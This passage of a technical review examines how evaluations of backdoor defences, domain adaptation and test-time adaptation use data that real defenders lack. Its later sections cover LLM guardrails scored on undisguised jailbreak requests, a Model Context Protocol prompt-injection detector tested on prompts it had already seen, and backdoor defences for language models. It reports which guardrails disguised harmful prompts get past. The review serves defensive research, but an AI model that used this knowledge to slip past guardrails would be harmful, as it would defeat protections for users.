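2. It trains a model on the weighted examples and adjusts the weights to increase the error on the rest.
3. It repeats the process with small random changes to the images and combines the resulting weights.
4. It selects the examples that appear most likely to be clean.

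The team tested META-SIFT across four datasets and twelve attack settings, and reported that it selected entirely clean base sets under a wide range of attacks. Defences that used these sets did at least as well as those that used randomly chosen clean images. The method can reject many clean examples because most defences need only a small base set.

META-SIFT removes the need for a trusted sample, but only for a defender who has the suspect training set, which a user with a downloaded model lacks. Its central assumption could also fail. The cats in hats from Khaddaj and colleagues are ordinary-looking pictures with correct labels, so a model trained on other cats might classify them without much error.

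### Using a pre-trained model in place of clean data

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a poisoned training set and no trusted sample. Its method, CGD, uses CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP can sort images into any list of named classes without further training.

CGD gives each training example two scores. The first is

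$$-\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{given label}\mid\text{image}),$$

which is high when CLIP considers the label unlikely, so a high score suggests that an attacker changed it. This score can't expose an attack that leaves labels correct. The second score is therefore the same quantity for a model trained on the suspect data for five epochs. It is unusually low for many images with triggers, because the model learns triggers quickly. CGD treats an example as clean if neither score is extreme. It fine-tunes the model on the clean examples, trains it away from the given labels on the most suspicious ones, and teaches it to copy CLIP's predictions on those instead.

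On CIFAR-10, CGD reduced average ASR over eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, while the best of eight competing defences reduced it to 20.3%. However, CGD uses CLIP, whereas competitors such as ABL work from the poisoned data alone. Under the gap identity, a win for the method with the extra resource does not show how the two would rank with equal access.

CLIP counts as extra access, even though anyone can download it, because it can replace verified images. The strongest evidence is in the same paper, where Xu, Yang and colleagues used CGD to select a clean subset from the poisoned data and gave it to defences that normally need trusted images, including Fine-Pruning and ANP. They report that these defences could do even better with the selected subset than with a trusted sample of 5% of the training set (2,500 images).

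The selected subset may also be much larger than the trusted one. If CGD discards the most extreme 20% of examples on each score, it keeps at least 60% of the training set, which is at least twelve times as many images as a 5% sample. The TARE sweep suggests that the extra data would help Fine-Pruning even if its quality were slightly lower. The improvement therefore reflects both CLIP's filtering and the larger number of images.

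CGD does not seem to need a very accurate CLIP model. With one that classified only 7.5% of images correctly, it still reduced ASR to 0.7% and lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy. When CLIP itself had a backdoor, CGD still removed the defended model's backdoor and did not pass on CLIP's. These tests reduce the worry that a defender has to trust CLIP completely, but they do not make the comparison with methods that lack CLIP any fairer.

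Most of CGD's improvement to the clean accuracy of WaNet models came from finishing their training. The paper reports that CGD made these models 3.4 points more accurate than they were with no defence, but WaNet is one of the three attacks whose models BackdoorBench leaves under-trained. When Xu, Xu and Zhu ran CGD on a WaNet twin with no backdoor, the twin gained 2.43 points, about two-thirds of what the backdoored model gained in the same experiment. With a schedule that reduced the learning rate, the twin lost 0.41 points.

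Baselines that could use CLIP should receive it too, as with the ImageNet networks in AdaptGuard and RFA. How much CLIP helps will depend on the task. CGD left an average ASR of 1.0% on German road signs, so CLIP evidently helps there. It may help less with classes that rarely appear on the web with a caption, such as one manufacturer's part numbers.

### Whether the budget changes rankings or only scores

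Contaminating the defender's data produces the clearest change in how the defences rank. With a clean base set, the ASR was 12.6% after I-BAU and 18.8% after Neural Cleanse. With contaminated sets, it was 81.8% after I-BAU and 62.7% after Neural Cleanse, even though Neural Cleanse's set contained almost four times as many poisoned images. A comparison that assumes perfectly clean data would therefore favour I-BAU, the defence that fails at a lower level of contamination.

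Changing the amount of clean data changed whether Fine-Pruning or fine-tuning was the better choice, although the methods' order did not reverse on either accuracy or backdoor removal. Fine-tuning lost less accuracy at every budget. Fine-Pruning removed more backdoors at every budget below 100%, and the two methods tied at 100%. With 500 images, only Fine-Pruning was useful. With the full training set, both worked, and fine-tuning lost slightly less accuracy. In the tests by Huo and Wolter, the same method stayed ahead and only the size of its lead changed.

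None of these experiments tested a label-dependent defence without any labels, so they don't provide the score that the user with the street photographs needs. The CIFAR-10 tests that varied the budget went no lower than 1% of the training set. Backdoored models lost 2.3 points to Fine-Pruning with a 5% budget and 3.8 points with 1%, and they would probably lose more with fewer images. But the trend can't be extended to zero, because the retraining step would have no labels to train on and someone would have to choose a substitute.

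The claim that rankings in published comparisons would change at a smaller budget is also only an inference. Pang and colleagues gave every baseline 2,500 labelled images, or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With 500 images, Fine-Pruning would probably lose more accuracy and fine-tuning would probably leave more backdoors in place. Both changes would favour their method, which needs no labels. But their method would also have fewer images, and its losses might be just as large.

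## Labels used for tuning rather than training

Almost every method has hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers must choose before training. They must also decide when to stop training, or which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved along the way) to keep. Researchers can truthfully call their method unlabelled because no label enters the training, even if they used labels to make these choices.

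Oracle tuning means choosing settings or a stopping point with test labels, attack success or other information that a real defender would lack. For example, BackdoorBench's rule for ANP picks the pruning threshold by attack success. Pang and colleagues do not say what data they used to tune the share of random weights in each layer. Few studies measure how much oracle tuning helps backdoor defences, and most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, which have studied the problem for longer.

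### Twenty settings and two ways to choose

Suppose the user with the street photographs tries a label-free defence with five learning rates and four training lengths, which gives twenty models. A researcher who has the true labels can measure each model's accuracy and keep the best. The user might instead keep the model with the lowest prediction entropy, which is the most confident on average. The table shows three of the twenty settings, with invented numbers. Of all twenty, setting 7 has the highest accuracy and setting 12 has the lowest entropy.

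| Setting | Accuracy on test photographs | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 0.52 |
| 12 | 64% | 0.31 |
| 18 | 41% | 0.47 |

The paper reports 71%, but the user gets 64%. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) call this loss the selection gap in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*

Now suppose an older method reaches 68% when the researcher picks its settings with labels and 67% when the user picks them by entropy. If the researcher uses labels for both methods, the new one leads by 3 points. The user would find it 3 points worse:

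$$\underbrace{71-68}_{\text{lead with test labels}}=\underbrace{(64-67)}_{\text{lead without them}}+\underbrace{(7-1)}_{\text{difference in selection gaps}}$$

This has the same form as the gap identity, except that the labels are used for tuning rather than training. It also shows that giving every method the same oracle does not by itself make an equal comparison informative for the user.

Some of the gap can be luck. If all twenty settings were equally good, and their measured accuracies scattered independently around 65% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the twenty would average about 68.7% and the best of eight about 67.8%. A method with more settings to try therefore gains more from oracle tuning, even if the extra settings are no better than the others. Measuring the chosen model on fresh labelled images removes this part of the gap.

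### Domain generalisation and the lead over plain training

In domain generalisation, a developer has labelled data from several domains and wants a model that works on a domain nobody has sampled yet. This is source-only access with more than one source. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing an algorithm's settings is part of the learning problem, so an algorithm without a rule for choosing them is incomplete.

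They built a test suite called DomainBed and compared plain training on the pooled data with eight specialised algorithms on seven image datasets. Each algorithm got 20 random settings per test domain. The team repeated the whole study three times with new random choices and trained 45,900 networks in total. They compared three selection rules:

- The training-domain rule sets aside some images from every training domain and keeps the model that is most accurate on them.
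- The leave-one-out rule trains with one training domain held out at a time, averages the accuracy on the held-out domains, and retrains the best setting on all of them.
- The oracle rule keeps the model that is most accurate on labelled images from the test domain. The team allowed one look per setting, 20 in all, and did not allow early stopping.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets and accuracy on one of them, Colored MNIST. In this dataset of handwritten digits, colour helps predict the label, but the relationship between colour and label changes in the test domain. The Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) algorithm looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains.

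| Selection rule | Plain training, all datasets | Best other algorithm, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average under any rule. IRM leads by nearly 12 points on Colored MNIST, but only when tuning uses test labels. That dataset accounts for IRM's slightly higher overall average under the oracle rule (69.2% against 68.9% for plain training). Averaged over the other datasets, IRM trails by 1.8 points.

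Selection was only one reason that published leads shrank. The team's plain training also beat the best earlier results on four standard datasets, which they credit to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They note that some competing algorithms might improve with the same techniques. DomainBed is therefore evidence against weak baselines as much as against oracle tuning, and only the Colored MNIST columns cleanly separate the effects of the two.

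Later work in the field still reports oracle results, but cautiously. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) prints a table for each rule and warns against comparing algorithms by the oracle one, because algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks have more freedom to fit the test data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) suggests reserving one whole environment for tuning, a compromise that needs no test labels. This works only if the reserved environment differs from the training data in roughly the same way as the test environment.

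### What domain-adaptation papers say and what their code does

In unsupervised domain adaptation, any use of target labels violates the assumed limits on data access. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, 35 of which had official code. Thirty of those repositories used the full set of target labels to select models. Three more used a subset of the labels or combined them with another criterion.

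The papers rarely reported this. Only 11 of the 35 explained how they chose their models, and the code matched the explanation in two of those. Six papers described a label-free method, but the code for five used target labels and the code for the sixth used a different label-free criterion.

The team then re-implemented algorithms from 20 papers and tuned them all with target labels, using 100 random settings per task. With equal tuning, the leads over DANN, an algorithm from 2016, were smaller than published. On the OfficeHome task where the lead was widest, papers from 2021 had reported an average lead of 20.3 points. The widest lead in the team's runs was 7.9 points. On Office31, a set of office objects in 31 classes, the widest lead fell from 15.7 to 5.6 points. The team used less training data and a slightly different accuracy measure, so not all of the shrinkage comes from better tuning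 of DANN.

Choosing models without labels reduced accuracy by more than these differences between algorithms. Over the six Office31 tasks, the best model in the team's pool averaged 89.8% accuracy, while the one picked by a common label-free criterion averaged 77.8%, 12 points lower. When the team tuned the algorithms equally, the best was only 2 points ahead of DANN on average. A developer would therefore gain more from choosing models better than from replacing DANN with the newest algorithm.

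### Label-free criteria and how they mislead

Source validation accuracy is the simplest criterion. The developer measures accuracy on held-out source images and assumes that a model that does well on them will also do well on the target. In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), the same team compared criteria on a million checkpoints from ten algorithms. Source accuracy was the best criterion on Office31 and OfficeHome but poor on a digit benchmark and on a larger dataset that includes sketches and paintings. It is unreliable when different features are useful in the two domains. The user with the street photographs has no source data, so they cannot use it.

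Prediction entropy needs only target images. For a model that gives class $j$ the probability $p_j$, the entropy on one image is

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,$$

which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class. Accurate models tend to be confident, but so does a model that has collapsed and gives the same answer to everything. Such a model has almost no entropy and almost no accuracy.

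A common correction is to reward variety in the predictions as well. The information-maximisation criterion is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions. A collapsed model scores zero because its average prediction is as narrow as each single one. This is the criterion that lost 12 points on Office31, so it avoids the worst failures but does not identify the best models. It also closely resembles the training objective of SHOT, one of the adaptation methods in the AdaptGuard tests, so a high score for a model trained with SHOT is weak evidence of accuracy because training has already pushed that score up.

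Soft neighbourhood density checks whether the model places each target image close to many others. A model that maps every image to one point gets an excellent score. In the 2021 experiments, this criterion chose a model with 3.2% accuracy on all six Office31 tasks, the same as random guessing among 31 classes. Discarding models with low source accuracy did not help.

Agreement between models can also stand in for labels. If most of a varied set of models classify a photograph as a stop sign, it probably is one. In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) used such votes as substitute labels to set the one parameter of their method for choosing among pre-trained models. The resulting value was within 0.01 of the one that true labels would have given. To pick the final model, the method instead relies on a person to label a few images whose labels would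 be most informative.

Agreement between models is misleading when they make the same mistake. Xiong and colleagues averaged the predictions of many models, each chosen by a different criterion from a different algorithm. When they adapted from one set of chest X-rays to another, the average reached 81.3%, close to the best single model's 83.5%. In the opposite direction, it reached only 55.1%, compared with 82.9% for the best single model, because too many of the averaged models were poor.

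These label-free criteria all estimate accuracy on ordinary images, so a backdoored model can score well on every one of them while its ASR is near 100%. Since most defences reduce accuracy somewhat, a defender who chose settings by these criteria would often pick the weakest one, which changes the model least and may leave the backdoor in place. The criteria can help a defender avoid ruining the model, but the defender needs another rule to decide how strong the defence should be.

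### Where model selection stood in 2026

Xiong and colleagues recently trained more than 80,000 models on brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, using ten adaptation algorithms, and compared 13 label-free criteria across eleven domain shifts. They chose among algorithms as well as settings, as a hospital would have to.

Averaged over the eleven tasks, the best available model reached 84.5%, while the model chosen by the best criterion reached 78.2%. Even the 78.2% figure overstates the performance of label-free selection, because the team used target labels to identify the best criterion for each task.

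In one of the brain-scan tasks, whether adaptation seems to help can depend on how models are selected. The table compares models trained only on source data with the full pool of adapted and unadapted models.

| How the team chose the model | Source data only | Full pool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 88.2% | 93.2% | 5.0 |
| Weighted source error (DEV-N) | 80.9% | 85.7% | 4.8 |
| Information maximisation | 84.2% | 83.2% | −1.0 |

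DEV-N gives more weight to source images that look like target images. Adaptation adds nearly 5 points with DEV-N and nothing with information maximisation. Scores varied by up to 7 points between repeated runs, so the small loss in the last row may be due to chance.

Comparing across algorithms is part of the difficulty. On the same task, source error ranked one algorithm's checkpoints reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.57 to true accuracy. The correlation was −0.04 among the leading checkpoints of all algorithms together. A criterion good enough for setting a learning rate may therefore be useless for choosing between two defences.

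A few target labels helped. Choosing by accuracy on 25 labelled brain scans, or on 5% of the target validation images for the other tasks, gave 79.5% on average. With 5 scans or 1% of the images, the average was 74.8%, worse than the best label-free criterion. Even 1% can be a lot to label, since it came to more than 260 images for one chest X-ray dataset.

### Test-time adaptation

In test-time adaptation, a model keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives while in use. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark of ten such algorithms, and found that choosing hyperparameters is very difficult because each batch changes the model that handles the next one. A setting that looks good early on can therefore ruin the model later.

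TTAB used test labels to tune the algorithms it compared. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), Cygert, Sójka and colleagues objected that this makes results optimistic and favours methods with more hyperparameters. They compared seven methods on five datasets under several rules for choosing hyperparameters. The table gives accuracy for four of the methods on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs on which the unadapted model scores 18.0%.

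TENT trains the model to make confident predictions. EATA does the same but skips unreliable and redundant images. AdaContrast trains the model to treat altered copies of an image alike. MEMO adapts to each image separately and then resets the model. "Consistency" in the last column means choosing the setting whose predictions change least between an image and its altered copies.

| Method | All test labels | 100 test labels | Source accuracy | Accuracy on another dataset | Entropy | Consistency |
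|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 31.4% | 30.3% | 28.0% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 29.8% |
| EATA | 36.0% | 32.3% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% | 23.4% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 3.9% |
| MEMO | 25.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 24.4% |

EATA is the best of the four methods when settings are chosen using all the test labels, leading TENT by 4.6 points. When settings are chosen on another dataset, it trails TENT by 16.5 points and does worse than no adaptation. EATA also had 16 candidate settings to TENT's 8, which gave oracle selection more options.

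The entropy column shows the collapse described above. TENT and EATA both train the model to lower its entropy, so choosing the lowest entropy selects runs that lowered it too far. AdaContrast fails in the same way under the consistency rule. Cygert and colleagues found that selecting runs by the quantity a method already optimises generally works badly. They usually came within a few points of the oracle when they selected runs of entropy-based methods by consistency, or runs of consistency-based methods by neighbourhood density.

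That advice held only for ordinary test conditions. When the team repeated the stream of test images ten times, selecting by neighbourhood density gave an AdaContrast model with 7.4% accuracy on a set of artistic renderings. Tuning on another dataset also became unsafe. TENT tuned this way fell to 28.7% on a smaller set of degraded images, compared with 60.4% under the oracle setting. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) had proposed this kind of tuning as good practice. It remains one of the few rules a deployer without labels can follow exactly, but the separate dataset has to resemble the real conditions in length as well as content.

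MEMO loses at most 2.5 points under any rule in the table, because resetting the model prevents errors from building up. A paper that reported only oracle results would hide this advantage, and MEMO would look like the weakest of the four. However, MEMO is about ten times slower than the others.

### Group labels in the validation set

Some models are accurate on average but fail on particular subgroups. A classifier trained mostly on water birds photographed over water may misclassify a water bird on land. Methods that correct this often need a group label for every training image, for instance by type of bird and background.

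Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, removed that requirement from training. Their method, JTT, works in two steps:

1. It trains an ordinary model for a limited time and lists the training examples that the model gets wrong. Many of these come from the groups on which ordinary training fails.
2. It trains a second model on the same data, with each listed example repeated several times.

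JTT raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training across four datasets. It closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, which uses group labels throughout training.

JTT's user must still choose how long to train the first model and how often to repeat the listed examples. If the first model trains too long, it may fit every example and leave the list empty. The team chose these settings by accuracy on the worst group in a small validation set, which requires group labels for that set. They say so in the abstract, and their analysis concludes that the validation labels are essential. The 75% result therefore applies only to a defender who has a small group-labelled sample.

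Researchers can also use such a sample to tune ordinary training. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) cites evidence that ordinary training becomes a strong baseline when tuned by worst-group validation accuracy. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) describes methods that also train on the group labels in the validation set, for example to predict the missing labels in the rest of the data. A comparison between JTT and these methods gives each access to the same labels, although they use them differently.

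Some later work drops group labels from validation as well. *Last Layer Re-Training* describes one such approach, which trains several prediction heads that disagree with each other and uses their disagreements to choose the most reliable one. It notes that the approach still needs enough examples from minority groups in the validation set. Developers must therefore collect data that includes those groups, even though they don't have to label which examples belong to them.

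### Detectors tuned on the inputs they will be tested on

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a cat given to a road-sign classifier. Researchers chose the settings of many detectors using sample outliers. If the test outliers come from the same dataset as those samples, the detector has already been tuned on the kind of outlier it is tested on.

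In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2019), Shafaei, Schmidt and Little criticised tuning a detector on the same kind of outliers used to test it, because a deployed detector will meet outliers that nobody chose in advance. They proposed a test with three datasets: normal inputs, one kind of outlier for tuning, and a different kind for testing. Existing detectors were unreliable on realistic images under this test. Hsu, Shen and colleagues raised a similar objection in *Generalized ODIN* (2020) and modified ODIN, a popular detector, so that it needs no outliers for tuning.

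Backdoor defences have the same problem, since a setting chosen against one trigger may fail against another. A defender can plant backdoors in their own models, tune the defence on those models and then keep the settings fixed. This uses no disallowed data, but how well the defence works depends on how closely the practice attacks resemble the real one. A paper that uses this method should report results on triggers not used for tuning.

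*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) already bars researchers from selecting models using the faults on which they are scored. The benchmark scores forecasting models on eight kinds of sensor fault and provides seven other kinds for training. This rules out oracle tuning but leaves researchers to choose models by their error on clean data, and the team found that rankings by clean error can differ from rankings under the worst fault.

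### When oracle tuning is useful

A reasonable argument for oracle tuning is that a new method and the rule for choosing its settings are separate inventions, and a bad rule can make a good method look bad. Musgrave and colleagues use the oracle to find the highest accuracy an algorithm can reach, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that an algorithm without a selection rule may still be a useful step in a research programme. The medical results support this argument, because if Xiong and colleagues had reported only label-free results, readers might have blamed adaptation for failures caused by selection.

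The argument supports reporting a ceiling, so the paper has to label it as one and tune every method the same way, including plain training and the undefended model. Comparing an oracle-tuned method with baselines at their default settings mixes the benefit of the method with the benefit of the labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask researchers to state how often they consulted the test labels, since anyone with unlimited access could train on them. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, likewise allows one query of the test domain per training run. With such limits, the result is only the best of the settings tried, and a wider search might find a better one.

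Giving each method the same number of queries does not remove every advantage. EATA had twice as many settings as TENT, which in effect let it learn from the test data a second time, so a limit per method would have to count settings too. A paper can report how accuracy rises with the number of settings tried, or at least give the median accuracy beside the best. On ImageNet-C, the median was 18.7% for EATA and 28.8% for TENT. Reporting these medians would have shown readers that EATA's best accuracy of 36.0% was hard to reach.

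Labelling a small target sample is often the practical way to choose a defence's settings. In tests by Cygert and colleagues, 100 labelled images usually brought accuracy within a point of the oracle, though EATA on ImageNet-C remained almost 4 points short. But a defender with 100 labels has more access than one with none. Musgrave and colleagues point out that anyone who has labelled target data should also train on it. If a label-free defence uses 100 labelled photographs to choose its settings, fine-tuning, NAD and ANP should receive the same photographs, and they are then no longer privileged baselines.

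## Language-model guardrails tested with text they would never see

A guardrail is a classifier or other check that a developer places around a language model to block harmful requests or answers. Many guardrails are small language models that read each prompt and label it safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the user gets a fixed refusal and the main model never receives the prompt.

Attackers disguise harmful requests, so researchers test guardrails on disguised prompts. Researchers make each prompt from a plain request in a public benchmark, so they have both texts. A deployed guardrail receives only the disguised prompt. If a researcher gives the guardrail the plain request, the test uses data the threat model forbids, even though it involves no labels or training.

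### Separating the guardrail's refusals from the model's

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the plain request changes a guardrail's results. A refusal can come from the guardrail or from the main model's own safety training, but most papers report only the total. A guardrail block replaces the model's answer with a fixed sentence, so the team counted blocks by searching the stored responses for that exact sentence. A separate language model then judged which of the other responses were refusals.

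The main test put WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. The team took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and disguised them using two published methods, which gave four combinations of model and disguise. The table shows the results for the 100 prompts in one of these combinations.

| Outcome | WildGuard reads the prompt as sent | WildGuard reads the plain request |
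|---|---|---|
| WildGuard blocked the prompt | 28 | 98 |
| Model refused | 21 | 1 |
| Model refused but still gave harmful content | 13 | 0 |
| Model gave harmful content | 35 | 1 |
| Neither a refusal nor harmful | 3 | 0 |

When WildGuard was given the prompt as sent, it produced 28 of the 62 refusals (45%). When it was given the plain request, it produced 98 of 99. Across the four combinations, its share of refusals rose from 41–45% to 99%, and attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%. Both runs would have the same description in a results table, because they used the same guardrail, models, prompts and judge. The 0% in the paper's title comes from a condition in which the guardrail received none of the request. That can happen in real use, so it is a weakness of the guardrail, not of the test.

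The share shows which system refused, not how much harm the guardrail prevented. Without WildGuard, attack success in the example was 57%. Its 28 blocks lowered this only to 48%, presumably because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. In a separate test, WildGuard also blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 harmless requests that the benchmark's makers had chosen for their difficulty.

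Zhang and colleagues devised this way of dividing up the refusals after collecting their first data. They therefore registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations, and both held.

### Grant inflation in three kinds of defence

The team uses the term grant inflation for the difference between a defence's result when the evaluator grants it the plain request and its result on the prompt as sent. They measured it for WildGuard, ECSO and SemanticSmooth. ECSO asks the main model whether its first answer was harmful and, if so, has it write a new one. SemanticSmooth rewords the prompt in several ways, collects an answer to each version and chooses among the answers by majority vote.

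The table shows attack success averaged over the four combinations, calculated from the published results. ECSO's undefended figure is different because the team attached an unrelated picture to each prompt, since ECSO's check runs only on prompts with images.

| Defence | Undefended | With the plain request | With the prompt as sent | Grant inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 51.8% | 1.0% | 37.0% | 36.0 |
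| ECSO | 49.0% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| SemanticSmooth | 51.8% | 22.0% | 20.3% | −1.8 |

WildGuard still helps when it reads the prompt as sent, but by 9 to 20 points, compared with 38 to 59 when it reads the plain request. ECSO has no statistically significant benefit in any of the four combinations. SemanticSmooth performs about the same with either text, because it uses the plain request only in the vote, after the model has written all the candidate answers.

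The choice of text also changes which defence looks best. With the plain request, WildGuard has lower attack success than SemanticSmooth in all four combinations. With the prompt as sent, SemanticSmooth has lower attack success in the two combinations that use the first kind of disguise, by 46 and 42 points, and WildGuard has lower attack success in the other two.

Tests of ECSO on commercial models gave similar results. Grant inflation was 18 to 60 points on six of the seven model-attack pairs. The largest benefit, on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, shrank from 63 points with the plain request to a non-significant 3 points without it. On the seventh pair, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECSO lowered attack success by 24 points with the plain request and 27 without it.

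The team had run the two versions of these commercial tests on different days, and scores for the same test could drift by up to 10 points between days. They therefore repeated four of the seven pairs, running both versions in one campaign. Inflation was then 23 to 49 points, down from 33 to 60. The benefit that had fallen from 63 points to 3 was 11 in the repeat, still not significant, so the original fall somewhat exaggerates the effect.

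They also repeated the whole experiment on the two open models. The twelve inflation figures changed by a median of 3 points and the three defences kept the same order, but one ECSO figure fell from 23 to 10 points. The evidence is therefore stronger for the order of the defences than for the size of the effect on any one of them, and it covers only two models and two kinds of disguise.

### A registered prediction that failed

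ECSO calls the main model up to four times. In the first call, the model answers the prompt as sent. In the second, it judges whether that answer is harmful. If so, it describes the attached image in the third call, and in the fourth it writes a new answer without the image. The last three calls each include the user's request, so an evaluator can use either text in each one.

Zhang and colleagues predicted that the plain request would help most in the second call, where ECSO decides whether to act. They tested this by including the request in one call at a time. In the second call, it changed attack success by between −3 and +4 points, and no change was significant. In the fourth call, it lowered attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two combinations where the full effect was large. In the other two combinations, including it in any single call made no significant difference.

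The plain request therefore improved ECSO's results by replacing the disguised prompt in the call that wrote the final answer, not by making ECSO better at detecting attacks. The model's safety training handles undisguised requests well, so ECSO was credited with resisting an attack that the evaluator had removed.

### How the plain request gets into a test

The team traced the problem to ECSO's released reference implementation, which fills every stage from a single prompt field. This is harmless when researchers test plain requests, because the user's prompt and the request stored in the benchmark are the same text. With disguised prompts the two differ, and there is no way to tell from the field which one it contains. A researcher who copies the code exactly can supply the plain request without noticing, and the run will finish normally with a better score.

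The team then examined four more released test programs and a widely used benchmark of harmful requests in images. The benchmark stores the plain request and the text sent to the model side by side, without marking which is which. One defence's code stores both texts but never reads the plain one. Another defence checks the model's answer instead of the prompt, so it cannot receive the wrong text. A third keeps the two texts in separate, documented fields, which is the fix they recommend.

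The paper's abstract describes these findings as the same structural gap, but the detailed findings are less serious than that suggests. The audit found no published score that the fault had inflated, and the only confirmed case is in the team's own ECSO results. This shows that the mistake is easy to make, but not how often researchers make it.

### How far the parallel with labelled images holds

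In both cases a defence receives information that it would not have in use. Clean labels usually go to an older baseline, while the plain request usually goes to the defence under test and adds to its measured benefit, as in the reversed form of the gap identity.

A defender can pay for labels but cannot obtain the plain request behind an attacker's prompt, because a defence that could recover it would already have defeated the disguise. Giving the plain request to every defence does not make a comparison fair, since doing so improved WildGuard by 36 points but did not improve SemanticSmooth.

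Testing a guardrail on the plain request can still be useful if the researcher labels the test clearly. WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 plain requests but only 28 to 30 of the disguised ones. It can therefore detect these requests when they are undisguised, so its developers would gain more from work on disguises than from adding categories of harm.

### Test prompts that a detector has already seen

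A detector can also gain an unfair advantage if its training or reference material contains the test prompts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found this in their own system, CASCADE. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text the model will read, such as a tool's description, to make it follow the attacker instead of the user.

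CASCADE combines written rules with a score for how closely each input resembles a set of reference texts. It then allows the input, blocks it or refers it to a person. Of the 561 distinct reference texts, 412 appeared word for word in the 5,000-record test corpus.

CASCADE detected 92.4% of the 303 standalone malicious texts that matched its reference set and 83.2% of the 642 that did not. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole nine-point gap. Removing all matching records from the test hardly changed the overall detection rate, which went from 94.8% to 94.9% with referrals counted as detections, and an earlier version of the paper had concluded that the overlap did not inflate the results. The overall rate hid the advantage because removing the matching records also made the test easier. Nine in ten of those records were standalone texts, while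 about two-thirds of the corpus consisted of texts inside fixed templates, which were easier for CASCADE.

The templates also revealed which texts were malicious, because the four malicious templates each contained attack wording of their own and appeared only around malicious texts. A rule that looked only for those templates detected 72.8% of malicious records with no false alarms. CASCADE's standalone rule engine, with 93 patterns, detected 61.1%.

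In another part of the test, the wrong text made CASCADE look worse. Its output check is designed to read responses from outside tools, but the corpus contained none, so the program gave it the first 100 characters of each input. In the version without a language-model reviewer, this check caused all 23 outright denials of harmless requests, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.

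Outsiders cannot check the overlap directly for most public guardrails because they do not have the training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) instead compared ten guardrails on prompts from public datasets and on 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts.

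The 57-point drop doesn't measure contamination alone, because the two sets also differ in other ways. Many of the new prompts present harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may be harder to recognise. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

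Holding out whole datasets is a more controlled test. The researcher trains a detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this method to 18 datasets and checks for near-duplicates between them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites a finding that detectors' area under the ROC curve is several points higher with standard splits than with this method.

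### What backdoor defences for language models assume

Backdoor defences for language models also differ in what they require. The defender in *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) has a private clean dataset but no trusted model or knowledge of the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also assumes no knowledge of the trigger and allows a small set of verified clean samples. *Lethe* (2025) trains a second model on clean data equal to less than 10% of the training samples, then merges it with the suspect model. *Plato's Form* (2026) requires a collection of paired clean and backdoored models. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) presents a training method that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour the attacker wants.

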